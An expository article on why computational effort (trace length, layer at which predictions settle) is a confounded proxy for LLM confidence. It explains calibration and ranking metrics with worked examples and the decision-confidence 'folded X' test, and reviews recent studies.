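# Separating model confidence from computational effort in measuring model uncertainty

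## What confidence and computational effort are, and how they get confused

A language model's confidence in an answer is the probability that the answer is correct, insofar as the model's internal state implies one. Computational effort is the amount of processing the model used to reach the answer. A reliable measure of confidence would help users decide which answers to accept and which to check. Effort is easier to measure. Anyone can count how much text a model writes before it answers, and anyone with access to the model's internals can look for the stage of processing at which its prediction stops changing. Researchers therefore often use effort as a proxy for confidence, reasoning that an answer that took a lot of processing was probably doubtful.

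Output length can sometimes indicate whether an answer is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length alone separated right from wrong answers on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.965. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance.) But when the researchers tested the length signal on a benchmark they had not fitted it on, its performance fell in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. We would expect such a drop if length had partly been a proxy for something else, such as the difficulty of the problems or the usual length of answers to that type of problem.

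### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. A token i with logit z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits count, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. If two answers are in play and their logits differ by 2, the odds between them are e², about 7.4 to 1. The model then emits either the most probable token or one that it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

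The model has a stack of layers, often several dozen, between its input and its logits. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds a correction to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding, to get the logits.

In ordinary use, every token goes through every layer, so the hardware does the same work whether the processing is called "shallow" or "deep". Those terms describe an analyst's inference about which layers affected the outcome. A reasoning model does more computation when it writes a longer reasoning trace, the intermediate text before its final answer, because each extra token requires another full pass through all the layers.

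### Reading predictions from middle layers

Because each layer only adds to a running hidden state, an analyst can stop partway up and apply the final decoding step early. This is the logit lens. In symbols, with h_ℓ for the hidden state at layer ℓ and W_U for the unembedding,

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model always applies just before decoding. The result is a provisional prediction for each layer: what the model would have output had all later layers added nothing.

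The method takes little compute but can give misleading results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the method's average predictions were from the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a very small and a large model from the Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In two other models, the method often returned the input token in more than half the layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the problems in early layers to a mismatch of format, since the hidden state there may hold information, such as word position, that the unembedding cannot decode.

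Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a small translation for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The translation is trained to reproduce the model's own final distribution, whether or not that distribution favours the truth. This target matters because a probe trained on correct answers may pick up facts the model does not use. The choice of target also means that the same token can appear to settle earlier under one lens than under the other, so any estimate of the depth at which a model "decided" depends partly on the lens.

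*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to track predictions across the layers of four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English text, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers changed roughly 80% of those early predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the models spent about the first half of their layers moving the permitted options to the top of the ranking and the rest choosing among them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens by copying a hidden state from a sentiment task ("positive" or "negative") into the model as it processed a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered with a sentiment word when it was copied at a late one.

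### One question, several quantities

Suppose a model must choose the capital of Illinois from (A) Chicago, (B) Springfield, (C) Peoria and (D) Rockford, and its logits for the four letters are 4, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax over these four logits gives Chicago a probability of 0.92, Springfield 0.05, and Peoria and Rockford 0.02 each. Preference strength is how much more probability the model gives one possible output than its rivals, whether or not that output is correct. Here the model strongly prefers Chicago, although the capital is Springfield. Springfield is a less-preferred output here, meaning one to which the model gives less probability than to a rival in the same context.

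In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) warn against reading a figure like the 0.92 as the model's confidence without a test. A gap between logits may reflect the evidence on which correctness depends, or it may be a rough score that includes irrelevant factors, and either could predict correctness fairly well. One of their tasks shows such a factor. Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether the upper or the lower of two circles was larger, and according to the fitted curve it would answer "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equal, even though nothing in the picture favoured "above". In the Illinois question, a habit of choosing the letter A, or the city that appears most often near the word "Illinois", would raise the logit for Chicago in the same way.

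A question's difficulty for a given model is the fraction of repeated attempts that the model gets wrong. If the model answers twenty times with random sampling and says Chicago fourteen times and Springfield, the correct answer, six times, the difficulty is 0.7. This figure describes all twenty attempts together, and a single attempt may still end in a well-supported answer of Springfield.

A model's effort can be high or low whatever its preference or confidence, and whether or not its answer is correct. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a model may favour Chicago from an early layer and never revise it, so that it makes an error with low effort and a strong preference. It may instead write 600 tokens, noting that the largest city need not be the seat of government, and then give Springfield a probability of 0.99. Its effort is then high, and its confidence quite possibly is too. Or its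 logits for the four options may be almost equal, and it may immediately guess B, which happens to be correct.

Some of these patterns appear in real models. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*) gave models 42 questions about capital cities, including that of Illinois, each with a tempting wrong answer, and compared the probabilities of the right and the tempting city at every layer. GPT-2, the smallest model, gave the higher probability to the tempting city throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in the middle layers and then switched to the capital, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. A measure of how late the preference reverses would not distinguish GPT-2 from Llama-3.1 405B, because neither reversed, although only Llama-3.1 405B was right.

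Defining effort in terms of confidence can also confuse the two. Hu and colleagues, for example, treat a stimulus as needing little effort if the model is confident of the correct response in early layers. They also count the layers until a model consistently prefers the correct answer, and assign the full number of layers to a model that never does. This count suits their purpose of predicting how people respond to the same items. It could not serve as a confidence score, because computing it requires the answer key and every wrong final preference automatically gets the maximum value.

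### Why the quantities move together

The difficulty of a question affects both effort and confidence. When a question is one the model often gets wrong, the model tends to do more processing, and its internal state provides less support for whichever answer it gives. Effort and confidence are therefore negatively correlated, even if neither affects the other.

Difficulty is only loosely linked to effort, though, because how much a model writes depends on its training as well as on the question. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark on matching maps to street-level photographs, graded the difficulty of its items by how long people took on them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on the harder items. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote traces of nearly constant length at every level, although the fine-tuning had raised their accuracy. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found some agreement between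 trace length and problem difficulty on problems close to a model's training data, and none on problems with a different structure.

Effort and confidence may also affect each other directly. A model whose state does not favour any one answer may keep reasoning, so low confidence can lead to a longer trace. If that reasoning succeeds, it raises confidence. The correlation between trace length and confidence could therefore be negative or positive, depending on which effect is stronger.

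An output's improbability may itself increase the effort needed to produce it. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest a plausible mechanism. If early layers rank common tokens highest by default, a rare word has to displace one of them, however certain the model ends up being about the rare word. Gupta and colleagues found that articles and other determiners first reached the top rank around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest connections in the network for each prediction, varied how many they kept, and measured how far the output drifted from that of the full model. They classed predictions that needed more of the network as denser computation. Rarer words needed more of the network in every model they analysed for this.

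By contrast, the model's uncertainty was only weakly related to density. Across 13 models, the correlation between density and the entropy of the output distribution (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability) was between 0.06 and 0.28. Even at 0.28, entropy explains less than a tenth of the variation in density. Entropy is not confidence in the sense used here, but these low correlations suggest that the amount of computation is a poor measure of uncertainty.

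Neither study settles whether less-preferred outputs take more computational effort. A word can be rare in English and still be by far the most probable next word in context, as "Springfield" is after "the capital of Illinois is" for a model that has learned the fact. Kervadec and colleagues' analysis of rare words took only word frequency and position in the text into account, so the rare words may have occurred where prediction was hard. It is reasonable to suspect that improbability increases effort, and an analyst has to control for this, but the evidence is indirect.

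Finally, text length can affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness grade it is compared with. If a score multiplies token probabilities and each token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer scores about 0.35 and a 50-token answer about 0.005, even though the model was equally sure at every step. *U-Space* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers held the question and answer fixed and lengthened the trace without adding information. The uncertainty scores still changed, some rising and others falling, depending on how each score combined its values over the tokens. Length can also affect the grade, because the grader marks a trace wrong if it reaches the token limit before the model has answered, and some automatic graders treat long and short answers differently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a 2025 result that the AUROC is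 systematically distorted when the score and the grading both depend on length.

### Three rivals to the confidence explanation

On all four benchmarks in *U-Space*, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, although the two distributions overlapped a good deal. The causal picture allows three explanations for this besides the models writing more when they were unsure, so the difference alone doesn't show that length measures confidence.

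Hard questions draw both long reasoning traces and wrong answers, so trace length may identify hard questions without giving any information about a particular attempt. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates this effect from differences between right and wrong answers to the same question. But Wang's data include only one attempt per model and question, so the comparison on a given question is between different models. An analyst would need several attempts by the same model at each question to test whether length distinguishes its good attempts from its bad ones.

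Another possibility is that the wrong answers were mostly outputs the model rated as less likely. Random sampling sometimes picks a low-probability token, and an experimenter may force one on purpose. If unlikely continuations take more processing, effort will correlate with error, but the measurement will reflect how likely the output was and give no further information about whether it was true.

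The remaining alternative explanation is that the correlation is an artefact of length, which can affect how the score is calculated or how answers are graded. Length can reverse a correlation as well as inflate it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) related problem difficulty to how direct a path the hidden states take while the model writes. On competitive programming problems, the raw correlations were negative in all the models. After adjustment for length, they were positive in all six reasoning models, with a median of +0.41, and near zero in the matched models without reasoning training.

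These accounts can all be true at once, and a score affected by difficulty may still hold some information about confidence. To find out how much, the analyst first tests the score against correctness, using the tools for calibration (whether a stated 80% comes true 80% of the time) and selective prediction (answering only above a threshold). A score with no relation to correctness usually needs no further explanation. An exception is the human response times that Wang analysed, where the effect of difficulty and the effect of persistence on a single problem ran in opposite directions and nearly cancelled in the overall comparison. If there is a relation, the analyst works out what each competing account predicts and looks for cases where the predictions differ, especially among attempts at the same question. The analyst then adjusts for length and difficulty to estimate how much of the relation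 remains. The control for less-preferred outputs comes after that, because it usually takes a new experiment in which the model has to produce outputs it would not have chosen.

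## Testing whether a score tracks correctness

A score that tracks correctness may be calibrated, or it may only discriminate, meaning that it ranks correct answers above wrong ones more often than not. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports both calibration and discrimination because a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can look well calibrated even though its scores don't help identify the wrong answers.

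### Fixing the sign and grading the answers

Before looking at any results, the analyst writes down whether a higher or lower score should mean "more likely correct". For a token count or a settling depth, the hypothesis is that more effort means less confidence, so the analyst tests the negative of the count or depth. An analyst who picks the direction afterwards can never get an AUROC below 0.5, and in a small sample will often get a high one by chance. With six right and four wrong answers, a random score whose sign is chosen after seeing the results would have an average AUROC of about 0.66.

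Even a model's stated confidence can be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 models whether they would keep or withdraw each of 524 answers and whether they would bet on it, and combined the replies into a four-level scale. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers. Of those, 25.3% were correct, compared with 98.6% of the ones it withdrew, and its AUROC was 0.031. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.969, far above that of any other model in the study. But such a complete inversion could come from the model misreading the question, so an analyst would need to find the cause before relying on the reversed score.

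The analyst should also set grading rules in advance, especially for missing answers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave 80 models the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and extracted the answers by pattern matching. They dropped 17% of responses on average, some because a reasoning model had reached its token limit before answering. If the score is a token count, the responses cut off at the limit have the largest values in the data. Dropping them hides part of any relation between length and error, while counting them as wrong creates part of that relation through the grading rule, so both results are worth reporting.

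### The calibration curve, ECE and the Brier score

Suppose a model gives ten answers, two at each of five confidence levels, and six are correct. For each confidence level, the last two columns of the table show the results if a user accepts only answers at that level or higher.

| Confidence | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Gap after squaring the confidence | Coverage | Error rate |
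|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 100% | 0.40 |

A calibration curve plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the accuracies are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the curve rises overall but zigzags, as curves usually do when each point is based on only two answers.

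The expected calibration error summarises the distance from the diagonal. If group b holds n_b of the N answers,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With one group per value, this is 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.60) = 0.29. ECE is low when confidence matches accuracy within each group, but it doesn't measure how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. Assigning a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers would give an ECE of zero.

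The Brier score applies a penalty to each answer separately. With c_j for the confidence and z_j equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier = (1/N) Σ_j (c_j − z_j)²

If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty for stating confidence c is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest at c = p. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The ten confidences have a Brier score of 0.22. Using 0.6 for every answer would give 0.24, so by this measure the ten confidences are barely better than a constant.

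A single Brier score doesn't reveal whether the trouble lies in calibration or in ranking. The Murphy decomposition separates the two. Writing w_b for n_b/N and A for overall accuracy,

Brier = Σ_b w_b (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ_b w_b (accuracy_b − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called resolution, is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and the third depends only on how often the model is right. For the ten answers, the terms are 0.12 − 0.14 + 0.24. The confidences have useful resolution, but poor calibration cancels most of its benefit.

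### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. It compares each of the n₊ right answers with each of the n₋ wrong ones:

AUROC = (1 / (n₊ n₋)) Σ_i Σ_j h(s_i, s_j)

where h is 1 if the right answer i has the higher score, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores below two right answers and ties with one, which adds 2.5. The wrong answer at 0.7 adds 5.5 and the two at 0.6 add 6 each, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

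Squaring every confidence preserves their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the ECE falls from 0.29 to 0.23 and the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.17. Any transformation that preserves order leaves the AUROC unchanged, which is why calibration alone cannot repair ranking errors, as Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. The change of scale still matters to a user with a fixed threshold. Someone who accepts answers at 0.8 or above would keep six of the ten before squaring, with an error rate of 0.17, but only four after, with an error rate of 0.25.

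AUROC also penalises coarse scores because it counts ties as half. Among the 14 models in Cacioli's study with usable confidence, those that kept nearly all their answers tended to have a lower AUROC (a rank correlation of −0.80). Cacioli attributes this to the four-level scale, which leaves little to rank when most answers share the top level.

A risk-coverage curve shows how useful the ranking is to someone who can decline to answer. For a threshold t, coverage is the share of answers with a score of at least t, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, the error rate is 0.40 at full coverage and 0.17 at 60%. It rises to 0.25 at 40% coverage, because the wrong answer with a score of 0.9 is one of the four answers left. A user who wants only the most reliable answers would care most about that error, but AUROC gives it no special weight.

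The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, which is 0.21 for the five levels here. A perfect ordering would give 0.13, and a random one would give 0.40 on average. Analysts need these two values for comparison because the area depends heavily on the model's accuracy. For example, a random ordering gives about 0.05 for a model with a 5% error rate. In some versions of the measure, such as Cacioli's, higher is better because they integrate accuracy rather than error.

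DeepSeek-R1's confidence scale is inverted. Its accuracy falls from 85.3% on all answers to 55.1% on the most confident 30% and 11.3% on the most confident 10%, so a system that showed users only that last group would show them mostly errors. The study tested whether a quick screen, adapted from the checks that clinical psychologists use to detect unusable questionnaires, could identify such models beforehand. The 14 models that passed had a mean AUROC of 0.624. The three that failed averaged 0.357, or 0.520 without DeepSeek-R1. Some agreement was inevitable, since the screen and the AUROC both measure how the same replies relate to the same grades. When Cacioli screened on one half of the items and computed the AUROC on the other, the difference shrank but kept its direction in all 1,000 random splits. The study has no results on new models or other benchmarks.

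### Turning an effort count into a probability

AUROC and the risk-coverage curve can be computed directly from a token count or a layer number, but ECE and the Brier score require a probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point in explaining its choice of AUROC. Token counts can't be checked for calibration, because no share of correct answers would match a count of 1,400. Dividing each count by the length of the longest trace would put it between 0 and 1 but would not make it a probability.

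The analyst has to learn the conversion from graded answers and then test it on others. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b x)))

where x is the effort count. With a = 2 and b = −0.001 per token, a 500-token trace gets a probability of 0.82, a 2,000-token trace 0.50 and a 4,000-token trace 0.12. This works well if accuracy really does change smoothly with length. If it doesn't, the analyst can use isotonic regression, which assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It chooses fitted values m_i to

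minimise Σ_i (z_i − m_i)², subject to m_1 ≤ m_2 ≤ … ≤ m_N

with the answers in order of score. Wherever the data violate the order, it pools neighbouring groups and gives them their common average. The five groups in the example have accuracies, from lowest confidence to highest, of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so isotonic regression pools them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.

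The ECE on the same ten answers is now zero, but it would be zero for any data, because each fitted value is the accuracy of its own group. Testing the result requires answers that were not used in the fit. Isotonic regression can also hide a reversed relationship between the score and correctness. If the ten scores are put in reverse order, it pools all the answers and returns 0.6 for each, again with an ECE of zero. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which applies the method to single test items across a series of models, likewise warns that pooling can produce a flat line from data with large reversals. Logistic regression would fit the reversed relationship by making b positive. With either method, the analyst should first check the AUROC of the raw score, with the sign fixed in advance.

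A score may have almost no practical value even when it is converted into well-calibrated confidences. *Mat-Pref* (2026) trained a model on questions about inorganic materials and found that accuracy was 71.2% for traces under 1,000 characters, 61.2% for those from 1,000 to 2,000, and 55.0% for longer ones. Using those percentages as confidences would give perfect calibration on that data. But four fifths of the traces fall in the middle group, and the published counts imply an AUROC of about 0.52 for the three-level score, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

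The conversion can fail on a new dataset because it describes the relationship between effort and accuracy in the old one. Suppose the new problems need long proofs, and the model gets 80% of them right in about 4,000 tokens each. The logistic curve above would give each one a probability of 0.12. A different base rate causes the same kind of error. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to predict correctness from token count and 42 other features, using a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A balanced sample is suitable for comparing features, but the fitted probabilities would be far too low for a model that is right 90% of the time.

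A conversion that works for a whole dataset can fail for a subset of it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that sort short user requests into categories, after correcting their confidences with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. In Portuguese, one model had an ECE of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Some of that difference arises because ECE is inflated in small subsets, but the paper still calls for a check on each group. An effort count would probably do worse than these confidences, because its usual level varies so much with the type of task.

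### When calibration and ranking disagree

The broadest comparison comes from Tao and colleagues, who took three confidence scores from each response: one from the token probabilities, one that the model stated as a number, and one that a second model inferred from hedging words such as "probably". For GPT-4.1, the token-probability score was better calibrated than the stated number (an ECE of 0.074 against 0.176), but it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones less reliably (an AUROC of 0.684 against 0.748). Across models, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated for the hedging score.

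Two models at opposite ends of the accuracy range show how ECE and AUROC can give opposite rankings. On the hedging score, Phi-4-reasoning had an ECE of 0.064 and an AUROC of 0.601. It was right on 91.5% of the questions it answered in the required format, so uniformly high confidence was bound to be close to its accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, which was right on 24.8%, had an ECE of 0.356 but an AUROC of 0.763. Tao and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the model scoring the responses rated these failures as uncertain. Many of them were also wrong. The high AUROC therefore came largely from identifying badly formed responses, and is weak evidence that the small model could detect its own uncertainty.

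Scores can also have the same ECE but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and a readout from the model's internal state. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, and the 95% interval for the difference between best and worst included zero. Yet agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled ECEs come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so they are not perfectly comparable.

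Confidence scores from agents, systems that take many steps to complete a task, can rank runs well but be poorly calibrated. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. At the final step, the mean AUROC was 0.85 and the ECE was 0.34. Mean confidence was 65%, but the success rate was 31%. This gap equals the ECE, so the agents must have been overconfident at practically every confidence level. A user could still set a workable threshold, since flagging every run with a final confidence below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

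Both properties were worse halfway through a run. The ECE was 0.46, and none of the scores Li and colleagues tried, including several from token probabilities, had a mean AUROC above 0.60. They attribute this to agents switching from one line of search to another, which leaves earlier confidence scores referring to an abandoned path. On one benchmark, they grouped tasks by how often a model succeeded and compared confidence just before the last change of direction with confidence five steps after it. The AUROC rose from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard tasks, from 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones and from 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones. An analyst evaluating a score that changes during processing should therefore report when it was measured.

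The ECE figures should be read with some caution, because the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to retrieve useful information, while Li and colleagues compared the reply with whether the final answer was right. A model could be well calibrated about its next step and still look overconfident about its final answer. Two other prompts that asked about the final answer gave the same pattern of AUROC over time, although they tried these with only one model on two benchmarks.

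Training can lower ECE without improving ranking much. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidences that matched its eventual success on simulated household tasks. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the form of the reward. Mean confidence also fell, from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. Hathidara concludes that much of the improvement came from the agent learning this base rate. The final Brier scores, between 0.044 and 0.054, support this conclusion, since a constant confidence equal to the success rate would score about the same. Ranking did improve in the first three steps of each run, where the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

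### Sample size, resampling and bins

ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives two answers with confidence 0.8. The observed accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it differs from 0.8 by at least 0.2, and by 0.26 on average. For the ten confidences in the example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.22, so the observed 0.29 is little evidence of miscalibration.

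AUROC has no such bias, but it can vary widely from sample to sample. If a grader changed the wrong answer scored 0.9 to right, the AUROC in the example would jump from 0.83 to 0.98. Its precision depends mainly on the number of cases of the rarer outcome, so even a large test set may contain too few wrong answers if the model is very accurate. Cacioli suggests that models above 95% accuracy may need over 1,000 items for a stable classification. Tao and colleagues drew repeated subsets of MMLU-Pro for GPT-4.1-mini and found that both ECE and AUROC settled close to their values on the full benchmark once a subset held at least half the questions, or about 6,000.

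The number of questions matters more than the number of rows in the data. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models rate each response in six languages, and notes that the six copies share one grade and add no observations of accuracy. The same applies to steps within an agent's run, which all share the run's outcome. To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst should draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep every attempt at each one, recompute the measure, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results. Hathidara resampled whole tasks in this way for the agents that trained on live tasks. For the experiments on recorded runs, he resampled individual steps, and warns that these intervals understate the uncertainty. When fitting a conversion from score to probability, the analyst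 should also keep all attempts at a question on the same side of the data split.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. Merging the ten answers into two bins, with a boundary just below 0.8, reduces the ECE from 0.29 to 0.19, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Merging bins can never increase ECE. Bins of equal width are the most common choice, but if most confidences are above 0.9, nearly all the answers land in one bin. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Tao and colleagues tried both approaches and got similar results, which is more reassuring for a test of 12,000 questions than for one of 200. An analyst should fix the bins before seeing the results and report how many answers each bin holds.

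### A measure of difficulty can pass every test

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 90% success rate on each question in one half and 30% on each in the other. If every attempt is scored by the success rate of its question, the score is perfectly calibrated, with an expected ECE of zero in a large sample. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a constant score of 0.6. Its AUROC is 0.81, and answering only the easier half cuts the error rate from 0.40 to 0.10. Yet right and wrong attempts at the same question get the same score, so the score contains no information about an individual attempt beyond the difficulty of its question.

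Hathidara replaced each stated confidence from the first three steps with the average for its task, which removes everything specific to the attempt. This raised the untrained agent's AUROC from 0.689 to 0.825. Over all steps, the negative of the step number, a simple measure of effort, had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for stated confidence, because successful and failed runs differed in length. Within the first three steps, the step number's AUROC fell to chance.

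*Mat-Pref* acknowledges the same ambiguity in its data, where shorter traces could reflect either confident reasoning or easier questions. None of the measures can separate these two explanations, because they are calculated only from the answers' scores and grades, without information about which answers belong to the same question.

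## Telling confidence from difficulty and from preference

An analyst can test whether a score measures only difficulty by holding difficulty fixed and checking whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones. Statistical decision confidence, a framework neuroscientists developed to study simple choices by animals and people, makes this check precise. It also predicts how a confidence signal should behave on errors, which helps distinguish confidence from a preference for one answer.

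### Confidence as distance from a boundary

Suppose an observer watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether they are drifting left or right overall. The experimenter sets the evidence Δ, which is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion, and further from zero when more of the dots move together. The observer has only a noisy internal version of it,

d = Δ + ε

where the noise ε differs from trial to trial. The observer answers "right" when d is above zero and "left" when it is below. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, given d.

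In the simplest case, Δ is equally likely to be +s or −s, and the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule then gives

P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2s|d| / σ²))

When s and σ both equal 1, confidence is 0.60 if d is 0.2 from the boundary, 0.88 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The formula changes if the experimenter mixes several strengths of evidence, but a larger distance still means a higher probability of being right.

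The model predicts four signatures. Two of them are that, as Δ rises, the observer should choose "right" more often and the average signed score should rise. A crude preference could pass both tests, because they only show that the evidence affects the choice and the score. A stricter test is whether correct answers have higher scores than incorrect ones when the evidence is equally strong. For s = 1, the distance |d| separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80, even though the strength of the evidence is the same on every trial.

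The strictest signature is the folded X. As the evidence gets stronger, the score should rise on correct trials and fall on errors. With σ = 1, the model gives these averages:

| Evidence strength s | Accuracy | Mean distance, right answers | Mean distance, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Strong evidence usually puts d far on the correct side of the boundary. An error occurs only when noise pushes d back across, and because very large noise values are rare, most errors land just past the boundary. The density of a distance x from the boundary is proportional to exp(−x²/2) × exp(sx) among right answers and to exp(−x²/2) × exp(−sx) among wrong ones. Increasing the evidence strength s therefore shifts weight towards large distances among right answers and towards small distances among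 wrong ones. The same pattern holds for any score that increases with distance, so an analyst can run the test on raw logits without converting them to probabilities.

A score that depends only on difficulty cannot produce this pattern. Suppose the score is the accuracy at each strength, which ranges from 0.50 to 0.98. All trials of equal strength get the same score, so the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. The score also rises with strength equally for right and wrong answers, so it forms a single rising line instead of the two diverging lines of the folded X. Random error in the score would blur this line but would split it only if the error were related to which trials went wrong.

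The same test works for an effort measure such as token count, with the sign reversed. If token count reflects low confidence, then as the evidence gets stronger it should fall for right answers and rise for wrong ones. If it reflects only difficulty, it should fall for both.

Preference is harder to exclude. Suppose a model mostly follows the evidence but is occasionally drawn strongly to one answer, as with Chicago in the Illinois question. Its errors on strong evidence would then mostly come from that pull and could have large logit gaps. The error line falls if the noise has thin tails, as in a normal distribution, stays flat if the tails are exponential, and rises if they are heavier. But many small influences unrelated to the question can add up to nearly normal noise, so a score containing them would still pass the test.

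### The tests applied to answer logits

Kumaran and colleagues applied the four tests to the gap between the logits of two possible answers. They used four models that accept images as well as text. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly, while Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, wrote a reasoning trace first. The researchers cut off the trace at 90% of its length before reading the logits, because the gap saturates once the model has stated its answer.

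The models judged which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or rounder. Gemini did only the contrast task. A model without random sampling produces the same logits for the same image, so repeating a trial adds no noise. Kumaran and colleagues instead made many images at each stimulus strength and varied irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern or the position of a circle.

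Qwen passed all four tests on all three tasks. On the contrast task, the strength of the evidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit gap with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. The gap still predicted correctness within each of four bands of strength. Its slope against strength was +8.08 on right answers and −1.11 on wrong ones for the contrast task, and +7.21 and −3.70 for the size task. Gemini and Gemma 4 also showed the folded X, although the researchers dropped Gemma 4's size task because its accuracy was 50.9%. The one exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task. Its logit gap predicted correctness at fixed strength, but on wrong answers the gap stayed flat as strength increased. Kumaran and colleagues treat this as neutral evidence because the gap neither fell, as predicted, nor rose.

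The researchers then tested memory instead of perception by asking Qwen and Gemma 3 which of two cities had the larger population, with the ratio of the populations as the evidence. Qwen was right 61.8% of the time, and its logit gap had an AUROC of only 0.59, yet both models produced the folded X. A score can therefore have the structure of a confidence signal and still help little in deciding which answers to trust.

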